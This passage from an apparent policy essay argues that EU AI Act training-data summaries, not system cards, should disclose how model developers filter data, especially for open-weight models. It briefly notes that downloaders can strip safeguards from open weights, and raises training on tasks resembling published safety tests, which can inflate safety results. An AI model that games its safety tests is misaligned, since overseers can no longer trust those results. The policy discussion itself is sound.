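The case for using the summary rather than system cards is strongest for open models. Filtering training data matters most for these models because anyone who downloads the weights can remove other safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model. But the Code's safety chapter doesn't apply to open models without systemic risk, so the summary is the only account of their data that providers have to write.

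Some developers already publish this kind of information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that its developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, and will add filters for particular harms later. Readers can learn from these few lines what the filter covered and what it didn't, without seeing any of the filter's keywords.

Filtering won't always be visible in the list of sources, either. Anthropic is also studying a way to store sensitive knowledge in separate parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. A summary for such a model could list every source correctly and still not show which knowledge is switched on in the public version.

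A provider could cover most of what the experiments found to matter by answering three short questions: which categories of lawful but dangerous content it removed and roughly how much, whether it added documents meant to shape the model's values, and whether it trained on tasks that resemble its published safety tests. The third answer would probably be the most useful, because readers could use it to judge how far to trust the results in a system card. Anthropic answered that question for its own models in a blog post, which suggests that the answer is not much of a secret. Providers could keep scoring rules and filter settings in the confidential documentation for the AI Office.
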